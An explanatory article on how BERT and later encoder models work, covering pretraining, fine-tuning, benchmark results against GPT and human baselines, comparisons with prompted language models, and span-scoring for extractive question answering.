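# What BERT and other encoder models could and could not do before instruction-following language models

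## How a pretrained encoder works

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a neural network for analysing text that Google researchers released in October 2018. It takes a sentence or short passage and computes a list of numbers for every piece of the text. A small added component then turns those numbers into an answer of a fixed kind, such as "this review is positive" or "the answer runs from the ninth word to the eleventh". BERT does not hold conversations or write essays. Between 2018 and 2021, developers usually built systems that sorted texts, found names in them or answered questions from them by taking BERT or one of its successors and training it further on labelled examples of a single task. Models that follow written instructions, the kind behind chat assistants, came afterwards.

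### Tokens, vectors and attention

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 entries in BERT's case. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced the model, shows "playing" split into "play" and "##ing", where the hash marks mean that the piece continues a word. Because a neural network computes with numbers, each token then gets a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the smaller version of BERT and 1,024 in the larger. This vector starts as the sum of three learned vectors, which represent the token itself, its position in the sequence, and which of two text segments it belongs to. The surrounding words influence it only in the layers that follow, through an operation called attention.

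Attention is the core of the transformer, the network design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, proposed for machine translation. From each token's vector the network computes three new ones, a query, a key and a value, by multiplying it with three learned matrices. To update a token, the network takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token in the text (multiply the matching entries, add up the results). This gives one score per token. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the updated vector is the average of all the values under those weights. For the whole text at once:

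$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing with that length, because very large scores make the softmax's gradients so small that the model barely learns. In "on the river bank", a large weight from "bank" to "river" mixes information about rivers into the vector for "bank". Each layer runs several of these attention operations in parallel, then passes each token's vector separately through a small neural network. BERT stacks 12 or 24 such layers.

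The translation system of Vaswani and colleagues had two halves, an encoder and a decoder. In the encoder, each position attends to all the others, before and after it. In the decoder, the network sets the attention scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives them a weight of zero, so a prediction depends only on the tokens to the left. A decoder can therefore generate text by predicting the next token, adding it to the text and repeating. BERT uses only the encoder, while the first GPT, which OpenAI released a few months earlier, uses only the decoder. According to Devlin and colleagues, the smaller BERT model and GPT have nearly identical architectures apart from this restriction on attention.

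### Before BERT

Pretraining, the general training on unlabelled text that comes before any particular task, is older than BERT. For several years it mainly produced tables of word vectors, with one vector per word, using methods such as word2vec and GloVe. In his *BERT* slides, Devlin gives the standard complaint that "bank" has the same vector in "open a bank account" and "on the river bank". *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) introduced ELMo, which fixed this with two LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text one token at a time. One learned to predict the next word and the other the previous word. Peters and colleagues then froze the weights and fed the resulting vectors, as extra inputs, into whatever network people had already designed for the task. Each task therefore kept its own, sometimes elaborate, architecture.

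Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, used the same network for pretraining and classification. Their method, ULMFiT, pretrained an LSTM on 103 million words of Wikipedia, continued the training on text from the target task, and then trained it as a classifier. They unfroze the layers one at a time during classifier training, starting from the top, because training them all at once could erase what the network had learned in pretraining. With 100 labelled film reviews, the method matched a network trained from scratch on ten times as many. GPT followed the same plan with a 12-layer transformer decoder and a corpus of about 7,000 unpublished books. When Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, trained the same network without pretraining, its average score over eight tasks fell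 from 74.7 to 59.9.

### How BERT was pretrained

GPT's vectors depend only on the left context. ELMo's join a left-to-right vector to a right-to-left one, but the two networks that produce them don't exchange information between layers. Devlin and colleagues wanted every layer to use context from both sides, but with ordinary next-word prediction this would let the network see the word it has to predict. Suppose that word is "store" in "went to the store". In the first layer, the vector for "went" takes in information about "store". In the second layer, the position that makes the prediction attends to "went" and receives that information.

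Their way out was to hide some of the words, as in the fill-in-the-gap tests that teachers use to measure reading. This is masked language modelling. For each training sequence the software picks 15% of the tokens at random, which in a full sequence of 512 comes to about 77. It replaces 80% of those (61 or so) with a special mask token and another 10% with a random token from the vocabulary, and it leaves the last 10% alone. In the paper's example the text is "my dog is hairy" and the choice falls on "hairy". Eight times in ten the network gets "my dog is" and a mask, one time in ten it gets "my dog is apple", and one time in ten the sentence stays as it was. The target is "hairy" every time. From its final vector at that position the network computes a probability for each of the 30,000 vocabulary entries, and training raises the probability of the right one. He, Liu and colleagues (2020),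 in *DeBERTa*, write the quantity that training maximises as

$$\sum_{i\in\mathcal{C}}\log p_\theta(\tilde{x}_i=x_i\mid\tilde{X})$$

where $\tilde{X}$ is the altered text, $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of chosen positions, $x_i$ is the original token at position $i$ and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The other 85% of tokens serve as context and add nothing to the sum.

The random and unchanged tokens are included because the mask token never appears in the text of a real task, and a network that made predictions only at masks might produce poor vectors everywhere else. With the mixture, the input doesn't show which ordinary-looking tokens the network will have to predict, so the network needs a usable vector for all of them. The mixture made only a small difference in tests by Devlin and colleagues. Accuracy on an entailment task after fine-tuning was 84.3% when they used the mask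 token every time and 84.2% with the mixture. On finding names, the mixture improved the score by half a point after fine-tuning and by 0.9 points with the encoder's weights frozen. The figure of 15% is also a compromise. Devlin explains in the slides that less masking yields fewer predictions per pass, so training takes more computation, while more masking leaves too little context.

BERT had a second pretraining task, next-sentence prediction. Each input contains two segments of text, with a special classification token at the front and a separator after each segment. Half the time the second segment follows the first in the source document, and half the time it comes from somewhere else in the corpus. In the paper's example, the first segment says that a man went to a store, and the second says either that he bought a gallon of milk or that penguins are flightless birds. The network must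 predict whether the second segment follows the first, using the final vector of the classification token. Devlin and colleagues added this task because tasks like question answering depend on how two texts relate, which predicting single words does not directly teach.

Researchers disagree about whether next-sentence prediction helped. When Devlin and colleagues removed it, BERT's score fell by 3.5 points on a task of matching questions to sentences and by about half a point on two others. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) also removed it, but trained on continuous text instead of paired segments, and results stayed level or improved slightly. They suspect that the original test kept the paired inputs, which would have skewed the comparison. The task was probably too easy, since BERT got 97% to 98% of the pairs right. In *ALBERT*, Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019) conjecture that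 recognising the topic is enough, because a random segment is usually about a different subject. A network they trained on next-sentence prediction did no better than chance at telling whether two consecutive segments were in the right order.

Devlin and colleagues trained BERT on English Wikipedia (2.5 billion words) and a collection of books (800 million words). Training ran for a million steps of roughly 130,000 tokens each, or about 40 passes over the corpus. It took four days, on 16 of Google's TPU chips for the smaller model and 64 for the larger. The first 90% of the steps used sequences of only 128 tokens, because the computation attention requires grows with the square of the sequence length. The remaining steps used 512 tokens, which is also the longest input BERT can take. It has learned position vectors for only 512 places, so a user has to cut a longer document or feed it in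 pieces.

BERT-base has 12 layers and 110 million parameters (the learned weights), and BERT-large has 24 layers and 340 million. Most of BERT-large's parameters are in its layers. Each layer has four attention matrices of 1,024 × 1,024 and two other matrices of 1,024 × 4,096, which makes 12.6 million parameters per layer and 302 million for all 24. The vocabulary table adds 30,000 × 1,024, or about 31 million. The total is about 333 million, close to the 334 million that Lan and colleagues report. The BERT paper's figure of 340 million seems to be rounded up.

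### Fine-tuning and the output layer

Pretraining produces a network that predicts hidden words, which few people need. To adapt it to a task, an engineer replaces the part that predicts words with a new output layer, a small set of weights that start at random values and turn the encoder's vectors into the answers the task allows. The engineer then fine-tunes the network, which means training it further on labelled examples of the task.

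In natural language inference, for example, the task is to judge whether one sentence gives good reason to accept another, and the labels are entailment, contradiction and neutral. One pair in Devlin's slides is "Hills and mountains are especially sanctified in Jainism" and "Jainism hates nature", for which the right label is contradiction. BERT-large takes both sentences as one sequence and computes a final vector of 1,024 numbers for the classification token at the front. The output layer has one row of 1,024 weights per label, so it adds 3,072 weights to the model. The dot product of the vector with each row gives that label's score. If the scores are 0.2 for entailment, 2.1 for contradiction and −0.3 for neutral, softmax converts them to probabilities of 12%, 81% and 7%. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right label, here about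 0.2.

Training then calculates whether raising or lowering each weight in the network would reduce the loss, and changes the weight slightly in that direction. It adjusts all 340 million pretrained weights as well as the 3,072 new ones, which make up less than a thousandth of one percent of the total. Devlin and colleagues used steps between a fifth and a half of the peak size in pretraining, and went over the labelled data two to four times. Each result in their paper needed at most an hour of fine-tuning on a single Cloud TPU.

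Extraction means marking the words in a given text that answer a question or name a thing. For this, the output layer works on the vectors of all the tokens. A question-answering system needs just two new vectors, one that scores each token as the start of the answer and one that scores it as the end, for a total of 2,048 weights in BERT-large. The encoder has the same design for every task, but fine-tuning changes its weights and produces a separate model each time, so ten tasks result in ten full sets of 340 million weights.

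The alternative, used by ELMo, is to freeze the encoder and treat its vectors as fixed features. An engineer can run the encoder over the data once, store the vectors, and then try many small networks on top with little computation. Devlin and colleagues compared the two approaches on finding the names of people, places and organisations in news text. They measured F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of marked names that were right) and recall (the share of actual names that were marked). Fine-tuned BERT-base scored 96.4. With frozen weights, it scored 96.1 using the joined vectors from the top four layers and 94.9 using the top layer alone. Freezing therefore lowered the score only slightly here when the layers were chosen well. However, the frozen version needed a newly trained two-layer LSTM with millions of weights, whereas fine-tuning needed only a simple output layer. Devlin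 and colleagues also warn that the classification token's vector is not a meaningful summary of a sentence before fine-tuning.

### What the right-hand context was worth

BERT differed from GPT in its data and training settings as well as in direction, so comparing their scores cannot show how much BERT gained from reading the text on both sides of a word. Devlin and colleagues therefore trained a left-to-right version of BERT-base on the same data and fine-tuned it the same way. They compared it with a version that read both sides, and neither used next-sentence prediction. They tested both on several classification tasks and on SQuAD, a set of questions whose answers are stretches of Wikipedia paragraphs. All the scores come from development data, which researchers set aside for checking their models.

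| Version of BERT-base | SQuAD (F1) | Entailment (accuracy, %) | Paraphrase (accuracy, %) | Film-review sentiment (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked, both sides | 87.9 | 83.9 | 86.5 | 92.6 |
| Left to right | 77.8 | 82.1 | 77.5 | 92.1 |
| Left to right, two-way LSTM added in fine-tuning | 84.9 | 82.1 | 75.7 | 91.6 |

The ten-point drop on SQuAD occurs because a left-to-right network can't use the words that follow a possible answer. Suppose the question is when the town library burned down, and the passage reads "In 1911 a fire destroyed the town library". The output layer has to score "1911" as a possible start of the answer using the vector at that position. In a left-to-right network, that vector reflects the question and "In 1911", but not the later words about the fire and the library. In an encoder, it reflects the question and the whole sentence.

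The last row supports this reading. Devlin and colleagues added a new bidirectional LSTM on top of the left-to-right model, which recovered 7.1 of the 10.1 lost points. The remaining three points are a fair estimate of the benefit of using both directions during pretraining and in every layer. This is only an estimate because the left-to-right model was also trained to predict every next token, while the model pretrained in both directions predicted 15% of tokens.

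Reading direction should matter less for classifying a whole text, because a left-to-right model has read everything by the final token. On sentiment classification, direction made a difference of half a point. On paraphrase detection, however, the left-to-right model scored nine points lower, and adding an LSTM lowered the score further. Some of that gap may be noise, because the paraphrase dataset has only about 3,600 training examples.

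### Successors

Researchers soon improved on BERT without changing its basic plan.

- RoBERTa kept BERT's layers but trained them for longer, in larger batches and on ten times as much text (160 gigabytes against 16), with freshly chosen masks on each pass and no next-sentence prediction.
- ALBERT used a single set of layer weights over and over, shrank the vocabulary table and replaced next-sentence prediction with judging the order of two segments, which cut the large model from 334 million parameters to 18 million.
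- ELECTRA, from Clark, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *ELECTRA*, had a small network fill the gaps with plausible words and trained the main encoder to tell, for every token, whether it was original or a replacement.
- DeBERTa gave each token separate vectors for its content and its relative position, and brought in absolute position only just before the prediction of the masked words.

RoBERTa is the most informative of these models about which of BERT's limits lay in its design. Liu and colleagues kept BERT's architecture, still matched or beat every model published since BERT, and concluded that BERT was "significantly undertrained". ELECTRA's training objective lets the encoder learn from all the tokens instead of 15% of them, and Clark and colleagues used it to equal RoBERTa with less than a quarter of the computation. A low score from the original BERT is therefore weak evidence about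 what encoders in general could do.

### Zero-shot, few-shot and instruction-following

Fine-tuning requires labelled examples. In the zero-shot setting, a model does a task without any labelled examples of it. Radford and colleagues tried this with GPT before any fine-tuning, when it had been trained only on books. They added "very" to the end of a sentence from a film review and checked whether the model gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative" as the next word.

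The term "zero-shot" doesn't specify what a model was trained on, which can make a large difference. Devlin's slides apply it to a multilingual BERT that was fine-tuned on English entailment pairs and then tested on the same task in Chinese. The model had no labelled Chinese examples but plenty of labelled English ones for the same task, so it was zero-shot in a much looser sense than GPT was on film reviews.

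Few-shot means doing a task with a handful of labelled examples. These can be used to update the weights, as in ordinary fine-tuning, or included in the input text while the weights stay fixed. An instruction-following model is a language model trained to carry out tasks that a user describes in ordinary words. The user can change the task by typing a different request, whereas a fine-tuned BERT needs a new output layer and another round of training.

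## Sorting texts into fixed categories

Classification means assigning a text, or a pair of texts, to one of several predefined categories. Examples include filtering spam and deciding whether a film review is positive. A fine-tuned encoder represents each category only as a numbered row in its output layer, and it returns the number of the row with the highest score.

A separate list, which the model never receives, records that 0 stands for "negative" and 1 for "positive". An engineer could rename the labels "apple" and "pear" without changing any of the model's weights. The model learns what a label covers only from the training texts marked with it, unlike later systems that process the label's name as a word.

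The engineer also has to choose the labels before training. A news classifier with labels for sport, business and politics will assign one of those three to any text, including a weather report. Adding a weather label requires a new row of weights in the output layer and labelled weather reports to train on.

### The GLUE tasks

Researchers mostly compared models on GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a set of nine English tasks that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled from existing datasets. Seven of the tasks have two labels, and MNLI has three. In the ninth, STS-B, the model predicts a similarity score instead of choosing a category.

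| Task | What the model decides | Illustration | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is the sentence grammatical? | "The boy quickly the ball threw." | No |
| SST-2 | Is this sentence from a film review positive or negative? | "Two hours of my life, gone." | Negative |
| MRPC | Do two sentences from the news mean the same? | "Shares fell 4% on Monday." / "The stock lost 4% Monday." | Yes |
| QQP | Do two questions from the website Quora ask the same thing? | "How do I learn to swim?" / "How can I teach myself swimming?" | Yes |
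| STS-B | How similar are two sentences, from 1 to 5? | "A dog runs on the beach." / "A dog is running along a beach." | Close to 5 |
| MNLI | Does the first sentence entail the second, contradict it, or neither? | "The bridge closed for good in May." / "The bridge is open all year." | Contradiction |
| QNLI | Does the sentence contain the answer to the question? | "When did the library open?" / "The library, opened in 1911, has two floors." | Yes |
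| RTE | Does the first sentence entail the second? | "The minister flew to Oslo on Friday." / "The minister lives in Oslo." | No |
| WNLI | Does the second sentence, with a noun in place of the pronoun, follow from the first? | "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." / "The suitcase is too big." | No |

### Large and small training sets

Devlin and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of BERT for each task except WNLI, whose data they considered faulty. The table compares their test results with those of the first GPT, with the largest training sets at the top. CoLA is scored by the Matthews correlation, which on the scale used here is 0 for uninformed guessing and 100 for perfect answers.

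| Task | Training examples | Measure | GPT | BERT-base | BERT-large | BERT-large's lead over GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 392,000 | accuracy | 82.1 | 84.6 | 86.7 | 4.6 |
| QQP | 363,000 | F1 | 70.3 | 71.2 | 72.1 | 1.8 |
| QNLI | 108,000 | accuracy | 87.4 | 90.5 | 92.7 | 5.3 |
| SST-2 | 67,000 | accuracy | 91.3 | 93.5 | 94.9 | 3.6 |
| CoLA | 8,500 | Matthews correlation | 45.4 | 52.1 | 60.5 | 15.1 |
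| STS-B | 5,700 | Spearman correlation | 80.0 | 85.8 | 86.5 | 6.5 |
| MRPC | 3,500 | F1 | 82.3 | 88.9 | 89.3 | 7.0 |
| RTE | 2,500 | accuracy | 56.0 | 66.4 | 70.1 | 14.1 |
| Average | | | 75.1 | 79.6 | 82.1 | 7.0 |

BERT-large's lead over GPT averages 3.8 points on the four tasks with at least 67,000 examples and 10.7 points on the four with fewer than 10,000. These averages are rough because they combine points of accuracy with points of correlation, but the two entailment tasks, MNLI and RTE, both use accuracy and show the same pattern. The pattern probably arises because a network with hundreds of thousands of labelled pairs can learn most of what it needs from them, even after weaker pretraining, while one with 2,500 pairs depends much more on pretraining. GPT scored 56% on RTE, not far above the 50% that guessing would give. BERT-base, which is the same size as GPT, scored 10.4 points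 higher than GPT, and BERT-large scored 14.1 points higher, so size explains only a small part of the improvement.

Models with better pretraining still needed labelled examples. People score about the same on MNLI (92.0%) and RTE (93.6%), but BERT-large scored 16.6 points lower on RTE than on MNLI, even though RTE has two labels and MNLI has three. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, tested the effect of the amount of training data directly by fine-tuning BERT-large on part of each training set. On MNLI, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 76.4% with 5,000 examples, 66.5% with 1,000 and 61.8% with 500. Accuracy on film-review sentiment fell much less and was still 88.1% with 500 examples. Training BERT-large on small datasets was also unstable, so Devlin and colleagues restarted it several times and kept the best run.

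Labels from a related task could improve a model's accuracy. In *SuperGLUE*, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) raised BERT-large's accuracy on RTE from 71.6% to 79.0% by fine-tuning it on MNLI first.

### From GLUE to SuperGLUE

On the official GLUE average, which includes WNLI, GPT scored 72.8 and BERT-large 80.5. Nangia and Bowman estimated human performance at 87.1. By early July 2019, nine months after BERT's release, its successor XLNet had reached 88.4. Later that month, RoBERTa reached 88.5 with an ensemble that combined the predictions of five to seven fine-tuned models per task.

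Liu and colleagues built RoBERTa in steps, which shows roughly where the improvement came from. BERT-large scored 86.6% on MNLI's development data. Their first version, trained on a comparable collection of books and Wikipedia, scored 89.0%. Training on ten times as much text raised the score to 89.3%, and training for five times as many steps on that text raised it to 90.2%. Two thirds of the gain came before they added any text, although the first version had already processed about three times as many training sequences as BERT. On RTE, which has only 2,500 examples, the finished model scored 86.6% on development data, compared with BERT-large's 70.4%.

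Models had little room left to improve on GLUE, so Wang and colleagues built SuperGLUE, which has eight harder tasks. They kept RTE and the pronoun problem that WNLI was based on, and added tasks with longer texts and different formats. In one, the model reads "My body cast a shadow over the grass" and chooses between two causes, that the sun was rising or that somebody had cut the grass. In another, it judges whether "board" has the same sense in "room and board" as in a sentence about nailing boards across windows. BERT-large averaged 69.0, against 89.8 for people and 47.1 for always giving the most common answer. The gap between BERT and people is partly due to how the tasks were chosen, because Wang and colleagues ran a BERT-based model on the candidate tasks and dropped those it scored too well on.

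Models stayed below the human average for about a year and a half. RoBERTa scored 84.6. T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters and both an encoder and a decoder, scored 89.3. On 29 December 2020, a DeBERTa model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 89.9, making it the first single model to score above the human average. By 6 January 2021, an ensemble of DeBERTa models had reached 90.3.

In the results that He and colleagues report, the single DeBERTa model led people by 0.1 points on average, but people scored higher on five of the eight tasks. DeBERTa's lead came mainly from MultiRC, in which the model reads a paragraph and marks each proposed answer to a question as true or false. It outscored people by 9.1 points on that task, averaging the task's two measures. Without MultiRC, people would have been ahead by 1.2 points on average. He and colleagues did not claim that DeBERTa understood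 language as well as people do, and they pointed out that people can solve a new task with little or no demonstration.

### How researchers measured human performance

The people in these comparisons were mostly crowdworkers with a few minutes' practice. For each GLUE task, Nangia and Bowman gave workers brief instructions and 20 practice examples, and excluded anyone who got less than 65% of them right. Five workers then labelled each of 500 test items (145 for WNLI), and the majority answer counted as the human answer.

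The workers did worse than BERT-large on three tasks, with the largest gap on the Quora questions, where their F1 was 59.5 and BERT's was 72.1. BERT probably did better there because it had learned the dataset's labelling habits from 364,000 examples, not because it understood the questions better than people do. Nangia and Bowman could not write short instructions for the workers that matched those labels. On the items where all five workers agreed, the human average over GLUE rose to 93.7 and BERT's only to 83.5, though this comparison somewhat favours people because it leaves out the items they found hard.

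Human scores also depended on expertise. On CoLA, the grammar task, the crowdworkers scored 66.4, but an earlier study had measured 71.3 for five linguists. RoBERTa scored 67.8, which was above the crowdworkers but below the linguists.

Wang and colleagues took four of SuperGLUE's human baselines from earlier papers and made the rest with crowdworkers, who answered 100 test items per task. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) lists problems with these baselines. Models answered the full test sets while people answered only samples, which for one set of yes/no questions meant 3% of the items. An accuracy of 89% on 100 items has a standard error of about three points, so DeBERTa's lead of 1.4 points on that task could easily be chance. Recorded pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour. Nobody had recorded pay for MultiRC, the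 task on which DeBERTa's overall lead depended, and Declerck and colleagues suspect that poor pay explains why people got 18% of the answers wrong.

Some of the official answers are also wrong. In one item, the question is whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. The official answer is "true", although shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo according to the passage. This item penalizes a careful person and may reward a model that has picked up an accidental correlation with the label in the training data.

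*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) makes the broader criticism that a particular collection of English tasks became a general marker of progress in language understanding. Even if better crowdworkers had produced the human figures, a high average would support claims only about tasks like those in the collection. Two harder tests gave very different pictures of what encoders could do beyond such tasks.

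### Pronouns and common sense

The Winograd Schema Challenge consists of sentences in which grammar alone does not determine what a pronoun refers to. In one SuperGLUE item, Mark tells Pete lies about himself, Pete puts them in a book, and the next sentence is "He should have been more truthful." The model has to decide whether "he" is Pete. Most readers immediately see that "he" is Mark, because Mark told the lies.

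BERT-large scored 64.3% on this task, while people scored 100% and always giving the more common answer scores 65.1%. The test has only 146 items, so BERT got 94 right, one fewer than always giving the more common answer. That difference shows only that BERT had learned nothing useful from the 554 training examples, although its score is usually described as "slightly below chance". Wang and colleagues attributed BERT's low score to the small dataset and the lack of extra training data.

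They were probably right, because RoBERTa, with the same architecture as BERT, scored 89.0%. For the GLUE version of the task, Liu and colleagues had also changed the training, using a separate program to find other noun phrases in each sentence and training the model to score the right one above the others. DeBERTa reached 95.9%, or 140 of the 146 items.

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, uses this case to warn against judging the whole field by BERT. In a random sample of ten papers that analysed pretrained models at a leading conference in 2021, Bowman found none that covered a model released after summer 2019 and five that covered only BERT. A reader of those papers would have been comparing the successes of current models with the failures of a model nearly three years old.

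### Exam questions

Encoders did not recover in the same way on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) collected the questions largely from practice exams. They fine-tuned two encoders on existing question-answering datasets and about 1,800 questions of their own. RoBERTa-base scored 27.9% and ALBERT-xxlarge, the largest ALBERT, scored 27.1%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Crowdworkers scored 34.5%, and the researchers estimated, partly by educated guess, that experts would score about 89.8%.

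Encoders could handle the multiple-choice format. An engineer can join the question to each option in turn, have the output layer score each combination, and take the highest-scoring option. ALBERT-xxlarge scored 86.5% on RACE, a set of four-option questions from English exams for Chinese schoolchildren. But RACE supplies a passage that the answer depends on. An MMLU question about which blood vessel a surgeon has damaged comes with no passage, so the model needs to have learned the anatomy in training.

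The encoders probably failed more because they were small than because of their design. Both had well under a billion parameters, and Hendrycks and colleagues did not test a larger encoder. GPT-3, a decoder from OpenAI, answered with up to five worked examples in its input. The version with 13 billion parameters scored 26.0%, no better than the encoders, while the one with 175 billion scored 43.9%. UnifiedQA, a T5 model fine-tuned on other question-answering datasets, went from 29.3% with 60 million parameters to 48.9% with 11 billion.

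Language models have since largely saturated MMLU. OpenAI reported 86.4% for GPT-4 in March 2023, and by the end of 2024 several models had exceeded the estimated accuracy of experts. But small differences between high scores mean little. *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy* (2024) reports that shuffling the contents of the answer options lowered every tested model's accuracy, by varying amounts.

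### BERT in Google Search

Difficulty with law exams did not matter much for many practical uses. In October 2019 Google announced that it was using BERT in its search engine, and expected it to affect about one in ten English-language searches in the United States. Ranking search results is close to classifying sentence pairs, since a model can process a query and a passage together and score how well they match. One of Google's examples was the query "2019 brazil traveler to usa need a visa". Its older system did not properly account for the word "to" and returned pages for Americans travelling to Brazil.

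Bowman cites this announcement as an example of how widely language technology is deployed, in a passage about the racial and gender biases that such models typically show. A model can be accurate enough to be worth deploying and still have these biases.

### Fine-tuned encoders and prompted models in 2025 and 2026

Instead of fine-tuning a model, a developer can now describe the categories to an instruction-following model and ask it for the label. Early results on SuperGLUE tasks were worse than those of fine-tuned models. Declerck and colleagues quote 2023 zero-shot scores for ChatGPT of 85.2% on RTE and 58.0% on choosing causes and effects, where guessing gives 50%. By then, fine-tuned models scored above 93% on both.

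Newer language models come much closer to fine-tuned encoders. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT (a smaller relative of BERT) with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four public datasets: IMDB and SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews), AG News (four news topics) and DBpedia (14 kinds of entity, such as companies and films). The language models received instructions, either alone or with a few examples. The measure is macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 for each category.

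| Dataset | Training examples for the encoder | Best encoder (macro F1) | Best prompted model (macro F1) | Cost per million texts, encoder / prompted | Median delay in milliseconds, encoder / prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 25,000 | RoBERTa, 94.8 | Claude with examples, 96.5 | $33 / $2,120 | 622 / 1,315 |
| SST-2 | 47,144 | BERT, 94.4 | Claude with examples, 94.4 | $8 / $600 | 147 / 1,109 |
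| AG News | 120,000 | RoBERTa, 94.6 | Claude without examples, 91.4 | $10 / $441 | 189 / 1,435 |
| DBpedia | 560,000 | BERT, 99.4 | Claude without examples, 98.8 | $11 / $752 | 203 / 1,128 |

The encoders won clearly on news topics and narrowly on DBpedia, tied on SST-2 and lost on IMDB. They cost 44 to 77 times less to run. Those figures assume a server that is always busy and leave out the cost of fine-tuning and of labelling the training texts, so prompting might well be cheaper for a developer with only a few thousand texts to sort.

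The encoders' measured speed advantage was smaller than the paper's summary claims, where Valdes Gonzalez describes them as one to two orders of magnitude faster as well as cheaper. Claude took two to eight times as long as the best encoder, and on IMDB's long reviews GPT-4o, at 345 milliseconds, was faster than both BERT and RoBERTa. However, the encoders ran on two ordinary processor cores, without a graphics chip.

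All four datasets have been public for years, so GPT-4o and Claude may have been trained on the test texts and even their labels. If so, their scores are too high and the encoders' real advantage is larger than measured. Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2025) reduced this risk in *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* by keeping most of their test sets off the public web. They compared versions of XLM-R, a multilingual RoBERTa, with nine language models that received only instructions, using 14 test sets in English and South Slavic languages that covered sentiment, topic and genre.

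The language models did better here than on Valdes Gonzalez's news topics. Averaged over the test sets, GPT-5 ranked 2.3 out of ten, GPT-4o 2.4, the fine-tuned encoders 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 3.5. Most of the language models matched or beat the encoder on sentiment in parliamentary speeches, but the encoders beat most of them on topic and genre. This makes sense if language models already learn what "negative" means from their general training, while separating two policy topics requires the conventions of a particular coding manual. A model learns those conventions better from thousands of labelled examples than from a short definition.

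The models in this study differed far more in speed. On parliamentary topics, the encoder took 0.02 seconds per text, most language models took 0.6 to 1.4 seconds, and GPT-5 took 5.5 seconds. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues describe the language models as three to seven times slower, but by their own figures most were 30 to 70 times slower. The language models also sometimes answered with a label that did not exist, and the worst of them, a small DeepSeek model, did so on 8% of news articles. An encoder cannot do this, because every row of its output layer corresponds to a valid label.

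OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since these tests, so the accuracy comparisons probably understate what prompting can do now. Prices and response times also change, though a model with a few hundred million parameters will remain cheap to run.

Neither study separates the benefit of an encoder from the benefit of fine-tuning. *Dynamically Acquiring Text Content to Enable the Classification of Lesser-known Entities* (Alam and Riloff, 2026) does, because it fine-tunes a language model as well. One task was to assign little-known companies to 27 industry categories, using snippets from a Google search and 2,700 training examples. With the same snippets, GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap language model, scored a macro F1 of 60.1 when prompted. Fine-tuned BERT scored 69.9 and RoBERTa 74.1, but GPT-4o mini scored 81.7 when it was fine-tuned too. The models ranked in the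 same order when sorting healthcare providers into 17 specialties. On both tasks, the encoders' advantage over prompting came from the labelled examples, and a decoder trained on the same examples scored higher than the encoders.

The encoders kept a practical advantage because they output a probability for every category, which lets a user accept only the answers with a high probability. Alam and Riloff could not do this with GPT-4o mini. When they accepted only the industry labels to which Longformer, an encoder for long texts, gave a probability of at least 0.85, its precision was 96%, but it found only about 30% of the correct labels.

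## Extracting answers and names from a text

Unlike a classifier, which chooses from the same few labels for every text, an extraction model takes its answers from the text itself. It chooses where the answer starts and ends, and software copies out the words in between. Because the answer is always copied, the model can't invent a name or a date, but it also can't give an answer that the passage doesn't state word for word.

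### How the model scores a span

BERT reads the question and the passage as one sequence and computes a final vector $T_i$ for every token $i$. The output layer consists of a start vector $S$ and an end vector $E$. Devlin and colleagues define the probability that the answer starts at token $i$ as a softmax over the tokens of the passage:

$$P_i=\frac{e^{S\cdot T_i}}{\sum_j e^{S\cdot T_j}}$$

The end position uses the same formula with $E$ in place of $S$. The score of the span from token $i$ to token $j$ is $S\cdot T_i+E\cdot T_j$. The model returns the highest-scoring span with $j\geq i$, so the answer can't end before it starts. A passage of 300 tokens contains 45,150 such spans, but the model computes only 600 dot products because it scores each token once as a start and once as an end.

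Suppose the passage is "The mill closed in May 1962 and reopened as a museum in June 1987", and the question is when the mill became a museum. The scores below are invented, and every word not listed scores −5 or less.

| Word | Start score | Start probability | End score | End probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 3.0 | 11% | −1.0 | under 1% |
| 1962 | 1.0 | 2% | 4.5 | 62% |
| June | 5.0 | 83% | 0.0 | 1% |
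| 1987 | 2.0 | 4% | 4.0 | 37% |

The highest-scoring start is "June" and the highest-scoring end is "1962", but "1962" comes before "June" in the text, so they don't form a valid span. Of the valid spans, "June 1987" scores 9.0, "May 1962" scores 7.5, and the span from "May" to "1987" scores 7.0, so the model outputs "June 1987". If this were a training example, the loss would be the sum of the negative log probabilities of the correct start and end, or 0.19 + 0.98 = 1.17. Most of the loss comes from the end position, so the next update would mainly lower the end score of "1962" and raise that of "1987".

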